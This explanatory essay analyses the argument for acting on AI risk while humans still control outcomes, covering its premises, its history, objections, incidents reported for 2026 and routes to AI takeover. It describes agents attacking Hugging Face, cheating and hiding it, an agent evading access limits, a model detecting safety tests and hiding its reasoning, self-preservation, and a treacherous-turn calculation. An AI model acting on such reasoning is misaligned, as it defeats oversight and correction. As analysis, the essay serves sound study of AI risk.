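# The argument that AI risk must be dealt with while humans are still dominant

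## The argument and its premises

The argument for urgency about artificial intelligence (AI) risk, made in AI safety and AI governance, is that governments, companies and researchers should work on the risk now, while humans are still dominant. AI risk here means the chance that advanced AI kills most or all people or permanently ends human control over the future. Proponents hold that humans can still decide whether and how anyone builds AI more capable than they are, that this ability could end fairly soon, and that nobody could restore it afterwards.

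Humans are currently dominant in the sense that no other kind of agent can override what they collectively decide or do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom traced this dominance to the human brain. Other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but a modest advantage in general intelligence let humans develop language, technology and complex societies, with each generation building on the achievements of earlier ones. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves, and Bostrom worries that the fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way.

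The window for action is the period in which humans can still greatly change how AI development turns out. It may end before human dominance does. If a country came to depend on AI systems that it could not switch off without serious harm, its people might keep every formal power but have little real choice left. They might not notice that they had passed a point of no return, after which people who want to reduce the risk have lost most of their ability to do so.

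### The five premises

1. Humans can now decide how they build advanced AI.
2. AI systems may come that end this ability.
3. The loss would be lasting.
4. The time left is short compared with the lead time of the remedies.
5. Acting now does more good than waiting.

Therefore people should address AI risk now.

The first premise is about what humans are able to do, so someone can accept it without thinking that humans will decide well, or that any one company or government can decide for everyone else.

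The systems that most writers have in mind when they talk about the end of human control are superintelligent. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of cognitive work, planning and persuasion as much as mathematics. One route to it is recursive self-improvement, a process in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems better, so that progress may speed itself up. Whether it does speed up depends on how hard each further improvement is to find. Bostrom put this as a ratio. The rate at which a system's intelligence *I* grows equals the design effort going into it, *O*, divided by its resistance to improvement, *R*:

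dI/dt = O / R

Suppose the system does most of the work of improving itself, so that *O* rises in proportion to *I*. If *R* stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* also rises in proportion to *I*, because the easy improvements come first, intelligence grows linearly. Human control could end in either case, but linear growth would leave people more time to notice and respond.

Permanence matters because people usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes and repairing the damage. If the third premise is true, that repair would be impossible. The premise amounts to a claim of lock-in, a state of the world whose main features persist for a very long time because something actively keeps them in place.

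The claim about time compares how long the window will stay open with the lead time of a remedy. Lead time is how long a remedy, such as a treaty, a law or a research result, takes from start to effect. If a treaty on AI would take fifteen years to negotiate and bring into force, a ten-year window is already too short, while a fifty-year window leaves thirty-five years to spare. Whether the premise holds therefore depends on the remedy as well as on when superintelligence will arrive, and two people with very different forecasts can both accept it if they have different remedies in mind.

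Logically, the last premise is almost enough by itself to establish the conclusion. The other four are reasons to believe that premise, but they do not guarantee it, since all four could be true even if the available measures would do harm. Bostrom himself warned that solving some technical problems in AI may have negative value, because it would speed up machine intelligence more than it would advance the methods of controlling it.

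### Urgency, importance and probability

Urgency is the property of a problem that loses much of its solvability if people delay. Importance is how much is at stake, and probability is how likely the harm is if nobody acts. Writers on AI often run the three together, and a little notation helps to keep them apart. Let *V* be the size of the loss and *p* its probability if nobody acts. Let *s*(*t*) be the share of that risk which an effort starting at time *t* could remove. Starting now instead of after a delay *d* then prevents an extra expected loss of

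V × p × [s(0) − s(d)]

*V* represents importance, and the bracketed term represents urgency. To decide whether to act now, a person would still have to subtract the downsides of acting early and the value of anything they would have learned by waiting.

The slow brightening of the Sun is an important problem but not an urgent one. It will almost certainly make the Earth too hot for life in about a billion years. Waiting a century to think about it would do almost no harm. A parking meter that runs out in ten minutes is an urgent but minor problem. A large asteroid with a one percent chance of striking the Earth in ten years would be both important and urgent if a deflection mission needed eight years from approval to reach it. If governments waited three years for better measurements, it would be too late to deflect the asteroid, so the problem would be urgent even though the probability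 of a strike is low.

Two people who dispute whether the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2 percent or 20 percent are arguing about *p*. Even if they agreed on that, they could still disagree about how fast *s* is falling.

### Where the premises came from

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*, Alan Turing (1951) reasoned that machine thinking, once started, would soon outstrip human powers. At some stage, he said, "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas on the subject, credits Turing with the idea that takeover might follow machine intelligence quickly. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes another warning from 1951, in which Turing imagined people keeping the machines subservient by "turning off the power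 at strategic moments". Even then, Turing thought, the species would feel greatly humbled.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), doubted that anyone would use a machine's off switch in time. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he attacked the common belief that people can intervene at any moment in a machine they have made. His reasoning applies even to machines no cleverer than their makers. Machines do a limited range of tasks much faster than people, so people may understand what a machine is doing only after it has finished. He compared an operator who does not know when to use the switch to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work normally but who falls because he cannot sense where his limbs are.

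Wiener gave the example of a bottle factory owner who programs his factory for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. With a machine that outpaces its operators, Wiener wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He concluded that people should be sure of the machine's purpose before they start it. The example illustrates the premise about time on a small scale, since the human response takes longer than the harm, but the owner survives and can try again. Wiener came closer to irreversible loss when he discussed learning machines that might decide when to push the button in a war. He pointed out that nobody could train such a machine on real experience, because enough of that experience would probably have wiped out humanity already.

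The statistician Irving John Good brought recursive self-improvement into the argument. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, described a machine good enough to design a better one, and an "explosion" that might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. The standard form comes from Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first one would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability,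 spending twice as much would probably get them an ultraintelligent one. If so, people would have little time between seeing a machine as able as themselves and facing a far more able one.

Good drew nearly the opposite practical conclusion from the one that people now draw from his reasoning. His paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on the *early* construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. He was nevertheless uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and he mentioned that the human race might become redundant. His forecast was wrong, which is a reason for caution about predicted dates but does not undermine his inference from ultraintelligence to an intelligence explosion. The paper also shows that belief in such an explosion can make a person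 want to hurry towards it.

Bostrom added, or at least stated most sharply, the claim that losing control would be permanent. He wrote that humans have one advantage, which is that they build the superintelligence. But they probably get only one chance, because once an unfriendly one exists "it would prevent us from replacing it or changing its preferences". He based this on what he called instrumental convergence. A system with almost any final goal has reason to keep running and to keep that goal, since it will not achieve the goal if people switch it off or alter it. This holds even if the system hates no one. But the argument assumes that the system's goals reach far enough ahead and that it has the power to defend them, and a critic can dispute either assumption.

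Bostrom did not claim that time was short, and wrote that it was "no part of the argument" that AI stood on the threshold of a big breakthrough. He called problems urgent when people need the solutions before an intelligence explosion, whenever that comes, so he suggested that mathematicians and philosophers set some of the eternal questions aside for a while and leave them to more competent successors. Urgency in this sense gives people a reason to solve the control problem first, but no reason to start this year instead of in twenty years unless they also have some idea of how long the work will take. Bostrom partly addressed this, since he thought the problem of controlling a superintelligence looked quite difficult and expected early gains in understanding and in the number of capable people to compound. He also doubted that years were the right measure, because what would count was how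 much intellectual progress people had made on control by the time they needed it, and how skillfully they could use it.

A decade later the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, combined all the premises and added a timeline. He judged that AI systems able to compete with human experts, and then to surpass them, might be only a few years away. Such systems could improve themselves, which he thought would lead almost inevitably to intelligences that nobody could control. He described the choice to build them as irrevocable. He cited human cloning and advanced bioweapons as evidence that humanity can decline a technology. He proposed an indefinite hard limit on the total computation used to train a single neural network, and a limit on how fast such a network runs.

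Aguirre's case for acting now also assumes that people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI systems below the limit. If so, humanity gives up little by stopping there and can still choose, deliberately and collectively, to develop something stronger later. If the assumption is false, stopping would deprive people of substantial benefits.

### Accepting some premises and rejecting others

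A person can accept some of the premises without the others. In 2014, Bostrom thought the risk was high but did not claim it was near. According to Noema's *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, he told an interviewer that the catastrophic outcome was the more likely one as things stood. He wrote in his book that the intelligence explosion might be many decades off, but he still wanted work to begin. Someone who shared both beliefs, but also expected later researchers to make faster progress because they would have real systems to study, could deny the urgency without lowering their estimate of the risk.

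Campanella (2024) gives a more recent example in a commentary for Project Syndicate. He describes experts who regard superintelligence as far from an immediate threat, and he reports broad agreement that humans must still keep control of the technology. An expert who holds both views takes the danger seriously but thinks there is time to deal with it. Some of these experts also think that superintelligence may never become a threat, so they are a better example of people who deny the urgency than of people who believe the risk is high.

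The opposite combination is to think that time is short and humans are not in charge. Bostrom came close to it in his last chapter, where he compared humanity to many children playing with a bomb, each able to reach a separate trigger. He thought the chance that all of them would have the sense to put the bomb down was almost negligible. In the Noema interview he said that postponing superintelligence would be the sensible course if humanity "had our act together globally", implying that it did not. Aguirre reported in 2024 that people in the AI community, and even in policy discussions, often see the advance of AI as inexorable, though he disagrees.

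A person who accepts that picture can still grant that humans are dominant, since no other kind of agent is overriding them. But they deny that humans can act together on the decision, and this changes which remedies they think are worth pursuing. A treaty to stop development will look pointless to them, while research on how to control the systems that someone is going to build anyway will look pressing. The particular steps that Bostrom recommended were mostly of this second kind: strategic analysis, a base of informed supporters and donors, and technical safety work. The denial has a limit, because if no human action could change the outcome, *s*(0) would already be zero, the window would have closed, and there would be no reason to hurry.

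## Do humans control outcomes now?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up the comparison between humans and gorillas in *Human Compatible* (2019). What he called the gorilla problem is whether humans could keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that contained much more intelligent machines. Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally produced the lineage that led to humans. Gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow", Russell writes in a passage reprinted in Transpolitica's *The Control Problem*.

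In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that intelligence gives humans power over other species, that people will build systems with superhuman intelligence, and that humans will then have to keep power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. Humans collectively have a lot of it, while gorillas have very little, since a logging company can clear their forest whatever the gorillas do.

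The comparison with gorillas shows what it would be like for another kind of agent to override humans. It is a poor guide to the present, though, because the ancestors of gorillas did not know that they were founding the human lineage and could not have stopped. People who build AI know roughly what they are trying to build, and the first premise of the argument for urgency is that they could decide otherwise.

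### What human dominance rests on

Intelligence only partly explains human dominance. An unarmed person would lose a fight with a tiger, and Transpolitica attributes human control of stronger animals to technology and numbers as well as cunning. Human brains reached roughly their present size at least a hundred thousand years before anyone farmed or built a city. Over that period, the main changes were that people passed on more knowledge and, later, cooperated in larger groups.

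An AI system would therefore need more than cleverness to override humans, but it could quickly gain some of the other things it needs. Yoshua Bengio notes in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that one trained system could run as hundreds of thousands of copies, all working without a break. Russell expects general-purpose AI to have access to all human knowledge and skills.

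Physical infrastructure would be harder to acquire, because AI systems run on chips in buildings that people construct, power and repair. Prakash Narayanan, a technology optimist who spent almost twenty years in finance, relied on this in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira. He put his p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at about zero. He expects recursive self-improvement within a year, but argues that it will still have to wait for new data centres, which somebody has to pay for. This argument holds only as long as the people who pay for and build the data centres can refuse to.

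Because people control the hardware, they can also switch AI systems off, though doing so could cause a lot of damage. Transpolitica notes that large software systems run on many computers with separate power supplies, and that cutting all the power would stop transport, food production and health care too.

States and firms also depend on human labour and consent. Soldiers can refuse to fire, workers can strike, and customers can buy elsewhere. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup they were supposed to support collapsed within days. This dependence gives ordinary people influence over organisations much more powerful than any one of them. That influence would weaken if AI systems did the work instead (gradual disempowerment), or if people deliberately let AI systems make the decisions (handover).

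These supports need not fail together. An AI system might outthink every human and still depend on people to keep the electricity on.

### Three strengths of the premise

People mean at least three different things when they say that humans are in control:

- The no-rival claim: humans are dominant, so no other kind of agent can override them.
- The decision claim: some group of humans can decide whether anyone builds advanced AI.
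- The steering claim: humanity as a whole chooses where its future goes, and gets there.

The claim that humans steer outcomes asserts much more than the others, and history gives little reason to believe it. Humans had no rival in 1347, but they could not stop the plague from spreading across Europe. People have also warmed the climate, though nobody chose that outcome.

The argument for urgency depends on something like the decision claim, because a call to act is pointless if nobody can act on it. It also depends on the no-rival claim, because a human decision would not settle the outcome if some other agent could reverse it. It does not depend on the steering claim.

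The argument may need even less than the decision claim. In the formula, urgency depends on how far *s*, the share of the risk that an effort could remove, falls during a delay. If an effort starting now could remove 10 percent of the risk, and the same effort ten years later only 2 percent, waiting loses 8 percentage points. In a better-governed world, the figures might be 90 percent now and 85 percent later, a loss of 5 points. People there would have far more control over what happens to them, but the problem would be less urgent.

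The argument may need only the claim that people have more influence now than they will have later. Most evidence that human influence is weak doesn't contradict this claim. A critic would have to show that influence will not fall, or that it is already zero. But the comparative claim also gives less reason to act. If people can remove only a tenth of the risk, an expensive effort might not be worth making, however fast the opportunity is disappearing.

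### Humanity as many competing actors

One objection to the first premise is that humanity is not a single agent that can make decisions. Bengio accepts this description, though he wants action. He writes that if people could coordinate perfectly, they would not strictly need a technical method for controlling superintelligence, because everyone could refrain from any experiment with a non-trivial risk of producing an AI that nobody could control. But humanity is "not a single mind but billions of them", and he thinks the separate interests of countries and companies are driving a dangerous race.

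Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who are sceptical of predictions of AI catastrophe, similarly object that the goal of aligning AI with human intentions presumes a single human will. People do not even agree that AI should be programmed not to kill, since armed forces are already developing AI weapons to kill people.

Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes how a competition can continue even if every competitor hates it. Alexander uses the name of Moloch, the devouring god in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, for multipolar traps, in which each competitor gains by sacrificing something they all value. He explains that giving the system a demon's name helps show how little it resembles a being with a will (quoted in Moontower Meta's *Notes From Moloch*).

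A simple game shows how such a trap works. Two AI companies, A and B, can each race or hold back for safety. The payoffs are invented, and A's is listed first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns more by racing whatever B does, getting 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Alexander thought that spare resources, physical limits and coordination restrain such traps, and he expected technological change to weaken these restraints.

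If he is right, the steering claim is false. The decision claim is easier to defend, because the trap depends on the payoffs and people can change those. Suppose a government fined a company 2 points for racing. If its rival held back, the company would earn 2 by racing and 3 by holding back. If its rival raced, it would earn 0 by racing and 1 by holding back. Both companies would therefore hold back. Neither company can decide alone that nobody will race, but a government with authority over both can. If the companies are in different countries, the governments would have to agree, and they may be racing too.

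Governments have sometimes reached such an agreement. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, even though an individual producer could have profited by continuing to make them. But manufacturers had substitutes for those chemicals, and people who want superintelligence would probably not see anything else as a substitute for it.

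Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* gives a different reply, that Alexander seems to assume completely selfish behaviour and that the outlook improves if people are only 95 percent selfish. Whether so small a change is enough depends on how much a company gains by racing while its rival holds back. Suppose that each company also counts its rival's payoff, at a fraction *w* of the weight it gives its own. With the numbers in the table, holding back beats racing only if *w* is above 0.5. If racing alone earned 3.1 instead of 4, a *w* slightly above 0.05 would be enough, provided that each company expected the other to hold back too. A little goodwill can therefore be enough when competitors trust each other and have little to gain by racing, but the companies competing to build advanced AI have a great deal to gain.

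### Technology with a logic of its own

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and shapes society more than anyone's choices do. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner examined the idea of technology out of control, which does not require machines to have wills. He described reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they already have. For example, if a city spreads out along its motorways, its residents come to need cars, and then they vote for more motorways.

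Allan Dafoe suggested in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that determinism and the opposing view, that people shape technology through their choices, can both be right, depending mainly on the scale at which one looks. He also proposed that economic and military competition limits the paths a society can take, because a society that declines a useful technology may lose ground to one that adopts it. Japan's shoguns kept their country mostly closed to foreigners for more than two centuries. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan opened its ports, and within a few decades it had railways, factories and a modern navy.

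Competition may make it likely that someone eventually builds a useful technology, but people could still influence when it is built and with what safeguards. Although a twenty-year delay is short in the history of a civilisation, it could be long enough to negotiate a treaty or solve a technical problem. A permanent worldwide ban would be harder to maintain, because competition leaves people the least choice over long periods and across the whole world.

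To show how strong the economic pressure could be, Russell supposes that general-purpose AI raises everyone on Earth to a living standard considered respectable in a developed country. World output would rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, that permanent gain of $674 trillion a year would be worth about $13,500 trillion today. Russell says the momentum behind AI "appears unstoppable".

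The history of the leading AI companies also fits the determinist view. The founders of OpenAI, and later Anthropic, feared what companies such as Google and Meta would do with AI, and said their own laboratories would develop it in humanity's interest. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that the same market incentives then co-opted both companies.

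All of these writers treat people as having some control. Russell wants developers to build machines that are uncertain about what humans want and therefore defer to them. That would leave people with a choice about how to build AI, even if competition had taken away the choice of whether to build it. Schneier and Sanders's proposal to nationalise the companies makes sense only if a government can take decisions about AI away from the market. Market incentives are powerful, but they work through investors, managers and customers, and governments regularly forbid these people to do profitable things.

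### Control over descendants

The economist Robin Hanson objects that people were going to lose control of the future even without AI. "Our default future was never going to be aligned", he writes in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* on Overcoming Bias. He assumes that humans are culturally very plastic, and that over the last hundred thousand years cultures have changed at rates that roughly track technological and economic change. He also assumes that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times the present rate, a decade would bring five centuries' worth of change, and people might live to see descendants who were more powerful than they were and whose values they found alien.

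Hanson thinks AI systems would be less alien than many people fear. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he argues that competing organisations will design AIs to think and act roughly like humans so that they fit into roles humans now fill. He expects customers and liability law to push these organisations to test and correct the AIs. Hanson grants that AIs might slowly gain wealth until humans were no longer central to running civilisation, even if humans still had enough to live comfortably. He thinks this would be acceptable if the AIs had earned their position under the rules that now decide which humans run things.

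In an essay from his series on otherness and control, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith replied that Hanson moves too quickly from the claim that developers will train AIs to fit the human economy to the claim that the AIs will have values like ours. Carlsmith also doubts that laws and social pressure would go on protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. Hanson believes that the threat of punishment, much more than altruism, keeps people from seizing each other's property. If he is right, the safety of people's property depends heavily on who has the power to punish.

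Carlsmith takes the argument about human descendants more seriously. If human values would drift until future people made a world that was worthless by present standards, someone who cares about the future would have a reason to want more control over it. Such drift would therefore hardly show that losing control to AI is harmless.

Hanson points out that his readers are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix their descendants' values. Carlsmith replies that almost any beings, even ones who want to maximise suffering, will be glad of whatever process gave them their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection. Perhaps Aristotle would be, if someone could explain to him why slavery is wrong. Hanson cannot easily use this defence, because he denies that reasoning drove most of the change in values. Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's discomfort about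 trying to control what future people value.

Hanson's objection is a good objection to the steering claim, since no generation has decided what its distant descendants would do, but it does not affect the no-rival claim. When one generation dies, the next inherits its ability to make decisions, so humans remain dominant. If AI systems took over that ability, no later generation of humans would have it. Biology also probably keeps human values within limits that AI systems need not share.

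Hanson could answer that AIs would be descendants too. He asks whether it can matter so much that people make them with "metal and math" instead of through sex and parenting. The disagreement is then largely about which successors people should be content with, and facts about who controls what will not resolve it.

Hanson's own examples also support the decision claim. He writes that fifty years ago the public pictured a nuclear-energy future unusually vividly and in effect voted against it. He says people did much the same with the genetic engineering of humans. He regrets such decisions and fears that people will do the same to AI, a fear that would have little basis if people could not stop a technology.

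### Corporations and states as superhuman agents

A more radical objection is that humans lost their dominance to organisations long ago. *Why Not Just Think of AGI Like a Corporation?*, a video about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what human minds can do), describes corporations as agents that outperform individual humans across a range of cognitive tasks. Their goals, such as profit, differ from those of humanity as a whole. By this reasoning, a corporation is already a kind of misaligned superintelligence. Hanson also describes large firms and governments as "superintelligent", though he puts the word in quotation marks.

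Some people who accept the comparison between corporations and superintelligent AI want to control corporations much more tightly or abolish them. Others conclude that superintelligent AI will be about as manageable as a large company.

The main reply is that organisations are superhuman only at work that can be divided among many people. Boeing can design a better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But in 1999, Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, won a game against tens of thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. *Are corporations superintelligent?* adds that a company could never write an operating system in a minute, however many programmers it hired. It also argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, because Einstein was thinking at a different level.

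Corporations are also made up of humans, which limits what they can do to humans. Managers who break the law on a company's behalf can go to prison. Employees might help to sell cigarettes, but few would knowingly help to kill everyone, themselves included. A large company also has to deal with rivals, governments and customers that can act about as fast as it does. A company with only AI workers would have no staff who could refuse, and it might act much faster than any government.

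Legislators keep repairing laws as corporations find loopholes, and Bengio doubts that people would get many chances to make such repairs against a superintelligence. Negotiation might also fail. He argues that parties negotiate because neither is confident that it could defeat the other, and a superintelligence might have that confidence.

The comparison remains common enough that Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, asked people in October 2026 to stop making it. It fails as an argument against the no-rival claim, because an organisation that needs human members at every step is not another kind of agent. It is more useful as a reminder of how few people the decision claim covers. A state can override nearly any of its citizens, and most people have almost no say in what a large AI company builds. The decision claim is only that *some* group of humans can decide, and at present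 that group is mostly company executives, investors and the governments of a few countries.

### The evidence of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of its AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own. During the tests, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and published its findings in August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had exchanged messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

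The attack ran from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to OpenAI's August 2026 incident report, the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The Anadolu Agency reported at the end of July that Anthropic had also disclosed that its models breached the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April.

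The two writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents at Hugging Face acted of their own volition. They argue that agents learned to cheat and hide it because undetected cheating had earned them rewards during training. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately disabled safeguards it uses in its commercial products. The writers compare such episodes to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it will fail.

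This account of the causes may well be right, but a system does not need volition to escape control. Norbert Wiener's bottle factory had no volition, and its owner still found out too late. OpenAI discovered whose agents had carried out the attack only a week after it ended. The comparison with test flights also overlooks that Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. However, the incident is weak evidence about what agents could do against a careful developer, because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and secured the test badly.

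These incidents do not refute the no-rival claim. The agents acted without their developers' authorisation, but they did not defeat a determined human effort to stop them, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew. The incidents have less bearing on the decision claim, because OpenAI chose to build the agents and run the tests. They count against even a modest version of the steering claim, because the company with the most direct control over the agents neither chose what they did nor noticed it at the time.

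Both developers then stopped some of their work. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) that prepares its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until August 28. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic said it had halted cybersecurity evaluations by outside parties and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

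On September 20, an agent in a training run at OpenAI got around limits on its internet access. The company stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on September 28 that OpenAI had also shelved a model due for public release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised.

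These pauses are the best recent evidence for the decision claim. The companies stopped even though market incentives were as strong as Schneier and Sanders describe. OpenAI also chose when to restart its largest run, so it had not lost control of the process by stopping. But each company decided only about its own models, and neither showed that it could make a competitor stop. A company also loses much less from a two-week pause than from a two-year one. At about this time, people were calling in essays and public letters for the whole industry to slow down, which would have been a much harder test.

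The pauses offer weaker support for the no-rival claim. METR judged that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. Stopping agents that are trying to improve a test score does not show that people could stop agents that are trying to stay in operation. As for the steering claim, a few executives made the decisions to pause, and most of humanity had no part in them.

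The comparative claim requires a trend, which a few months of events cannot establish, but these events suggest watching how much a pause would harm people outside the AI companies. In August 2026, pausing mostly meant that the companies' own products would arrive later. If hospitals and banks come to depend on AI agents, switching the agents off will immediately harm patients and customers, and the people who can do so will be much slower to act.

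## How control could end, and when it becomes too late

People could lose most of their influence over AI long before any AI system ruled them. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that anyone planning around how much time is left should use this earlier date, the point of no return. People usually imagine a takeover as the day when AI systems have firm political control of the world and a monopoly on violence. Kokotajlo wrote that the point of no return might come years before even familiar milestones such as the deployment of superhuman AGI or a doubling of world output within four years.

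He had career plans in mind. Suppose a student expects a takeover in twelve years and starts training for a job in AI policy, where it will take her eight years to become useful. She seems to have four years to spare, but if the point of no return is only six years away, she will be two years too late. A treaty or a research programme would also have to take effect within those six years.

Kokotajlo credits the philosopher Toby Ord with the same idea. Ord noted that the effects of climate change are so delayed that people could lose the chance to prevent a disaster well before it happened. He advised focusing on "the time when you can do something about it".

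In one of Kokotajlo's three examples, a developer has a superhuman AGI that it still keeps isolated, but nobody knows how to align it, meaning to make it try to do what people want. Other developers will soon have their own versions and will deploy them unaligned, because there is no time to convince them of the danger. The first developer could oppose those systems only with its own unaligned one. The AI conquest might take years, but nobody could prevent it any more.

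In another example, weaker, narrower systems have spread through the economy. Companies improve what these systems can do much faster than researchers improve their safety. The systems earn so much money that political opposition defeats any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People who see the danger wish they had built a political movement earlier, when fewer interests opposed them.

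The last example needs little from AI except skill at persuasion. Factions with the most money and data have the best persuasion tools, and they use them until public debate is so tribal that nobody can get governments or AI developers to take AI risk seriously. Kokotajlo adds that the people who work on AI risk might fall out with each other or get worse at finding the truth. The point of no return would have passed while humans were still dominant, and without any AI system needing a goal of its own.

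Writers on AI risk describe three main ways human control could end once it is too late: AI systems seize control, human influence erodes, or people hand control over.

### Seizure

Paul Christiano headed safety at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing goals and making the decisions on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as ineffective as one private citizen trying to stop the US military.

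The path to losing control of AI could begin in training, where developers reward models for high scores. Christiano argues that this produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

A system with goals that conflict with its developers' goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise retrain it or shut it down. Bostrom used the term "treacherous turn" for the moment when such a system becomes strong enough to stop pretending. Its behaviour could change suddenly even if its goals stay the same. Suppose the system values taking control at 100, continuing to serve people at 10, and a failed attempt to take control at 0. Obeying is better by its own standards until its chance of success rises above 10 percent, after which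 rebelling is better.

Good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of good goals. Suppose engineers think there is a 20 percent chance that a model has dangerous goals, and that a model with such goals would misbehave in any test it did not recognise as one. If a dangerous model would recognise every test, it would pass them all, so the engineers' estimate should stay at 20 percent however many tests the model passes. If it would recognise only half of them, a single pass should lower their estimate to about 11 percent.

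The assumption that a model recognises half of its tests is realistic. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that OpenAI's Astra model could tell around half the time that it was in a safety test. When the testers told Astra that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote down much less. The testers informed OpenAI that they could not tell whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. These findings make Astra's good behaviour in tests weaker evidence that it is safe. They are not evidence that it has dangerous goals, because a model that recognises tests may have nothing to hide. More tests would help if the model recognised them at random, but the most informative tests, in which it appears to have a real chance to seize something valuable, may also be the easiest to recognise.

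The system then has to become able to win. Christiano thinks there could soon be billions of AI agents that outperform the best humans at almost everything and think much faster. He expects them to have advantages in hacking, persuasion, robotics and designing new weapons. He thinks the attack on Hugging Face followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would. It differed mainly in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at roughly 50%, though he says any such number is a subjective opinion.

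On this route, humans lose the chance to act, at the latest, when AI systems could defeat the people trying to stop them. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers an interview in which Christiano gives reasons why this might happen sooner. He says the leading developers have weak security, so if one of them built a very powerful system and delayed its release for safety's sake, someone might well steal the system or the methods for building it. The thieves would then act like the imitators in Kokotajlo's example. Christiano also doubts that developers assess risks well enough to notice when things start to go wrong.

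An outside observer might notice nothing either. New models would score better on tests, and reports of cheating might become rarer, either because developers had stopped it or because the models had become better at hiding it. When the systems acted, the change would be abrupt and probably obvious.

Some researchers think this route is unlikely. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his job in AI safety because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that no new model will gain a decisive advantage, because new models require so much capital, improve fairly slowly during training and have so far followed a very smooth trend. He concludes that developers can fail at alignment many times and learn from their mistakes. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, likewise says that developers can improve their safeguards in step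 with their models.

This is a good reply to the fear that a single machine will leap ahead of the world overnight. It is weaker against Christiano, who expects progress to speed up as AI takes over AI research, and who worries about large numbers of systems acting together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together, and none needed to be far ahead of rival models. Smooth progress would not rule out a treacherous turn either. An AI that would turn on humans at a 10 percent chance of success would still reach that point if its chances rose gradually from 5 to 15 percent. Learning from mistakes should work if the failures that developers can observe in weak models resemble those of strong models. But if strong models fail mainly by hiding their goals until they can win, practice on weak models may teach developers little about them.

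### Erosion

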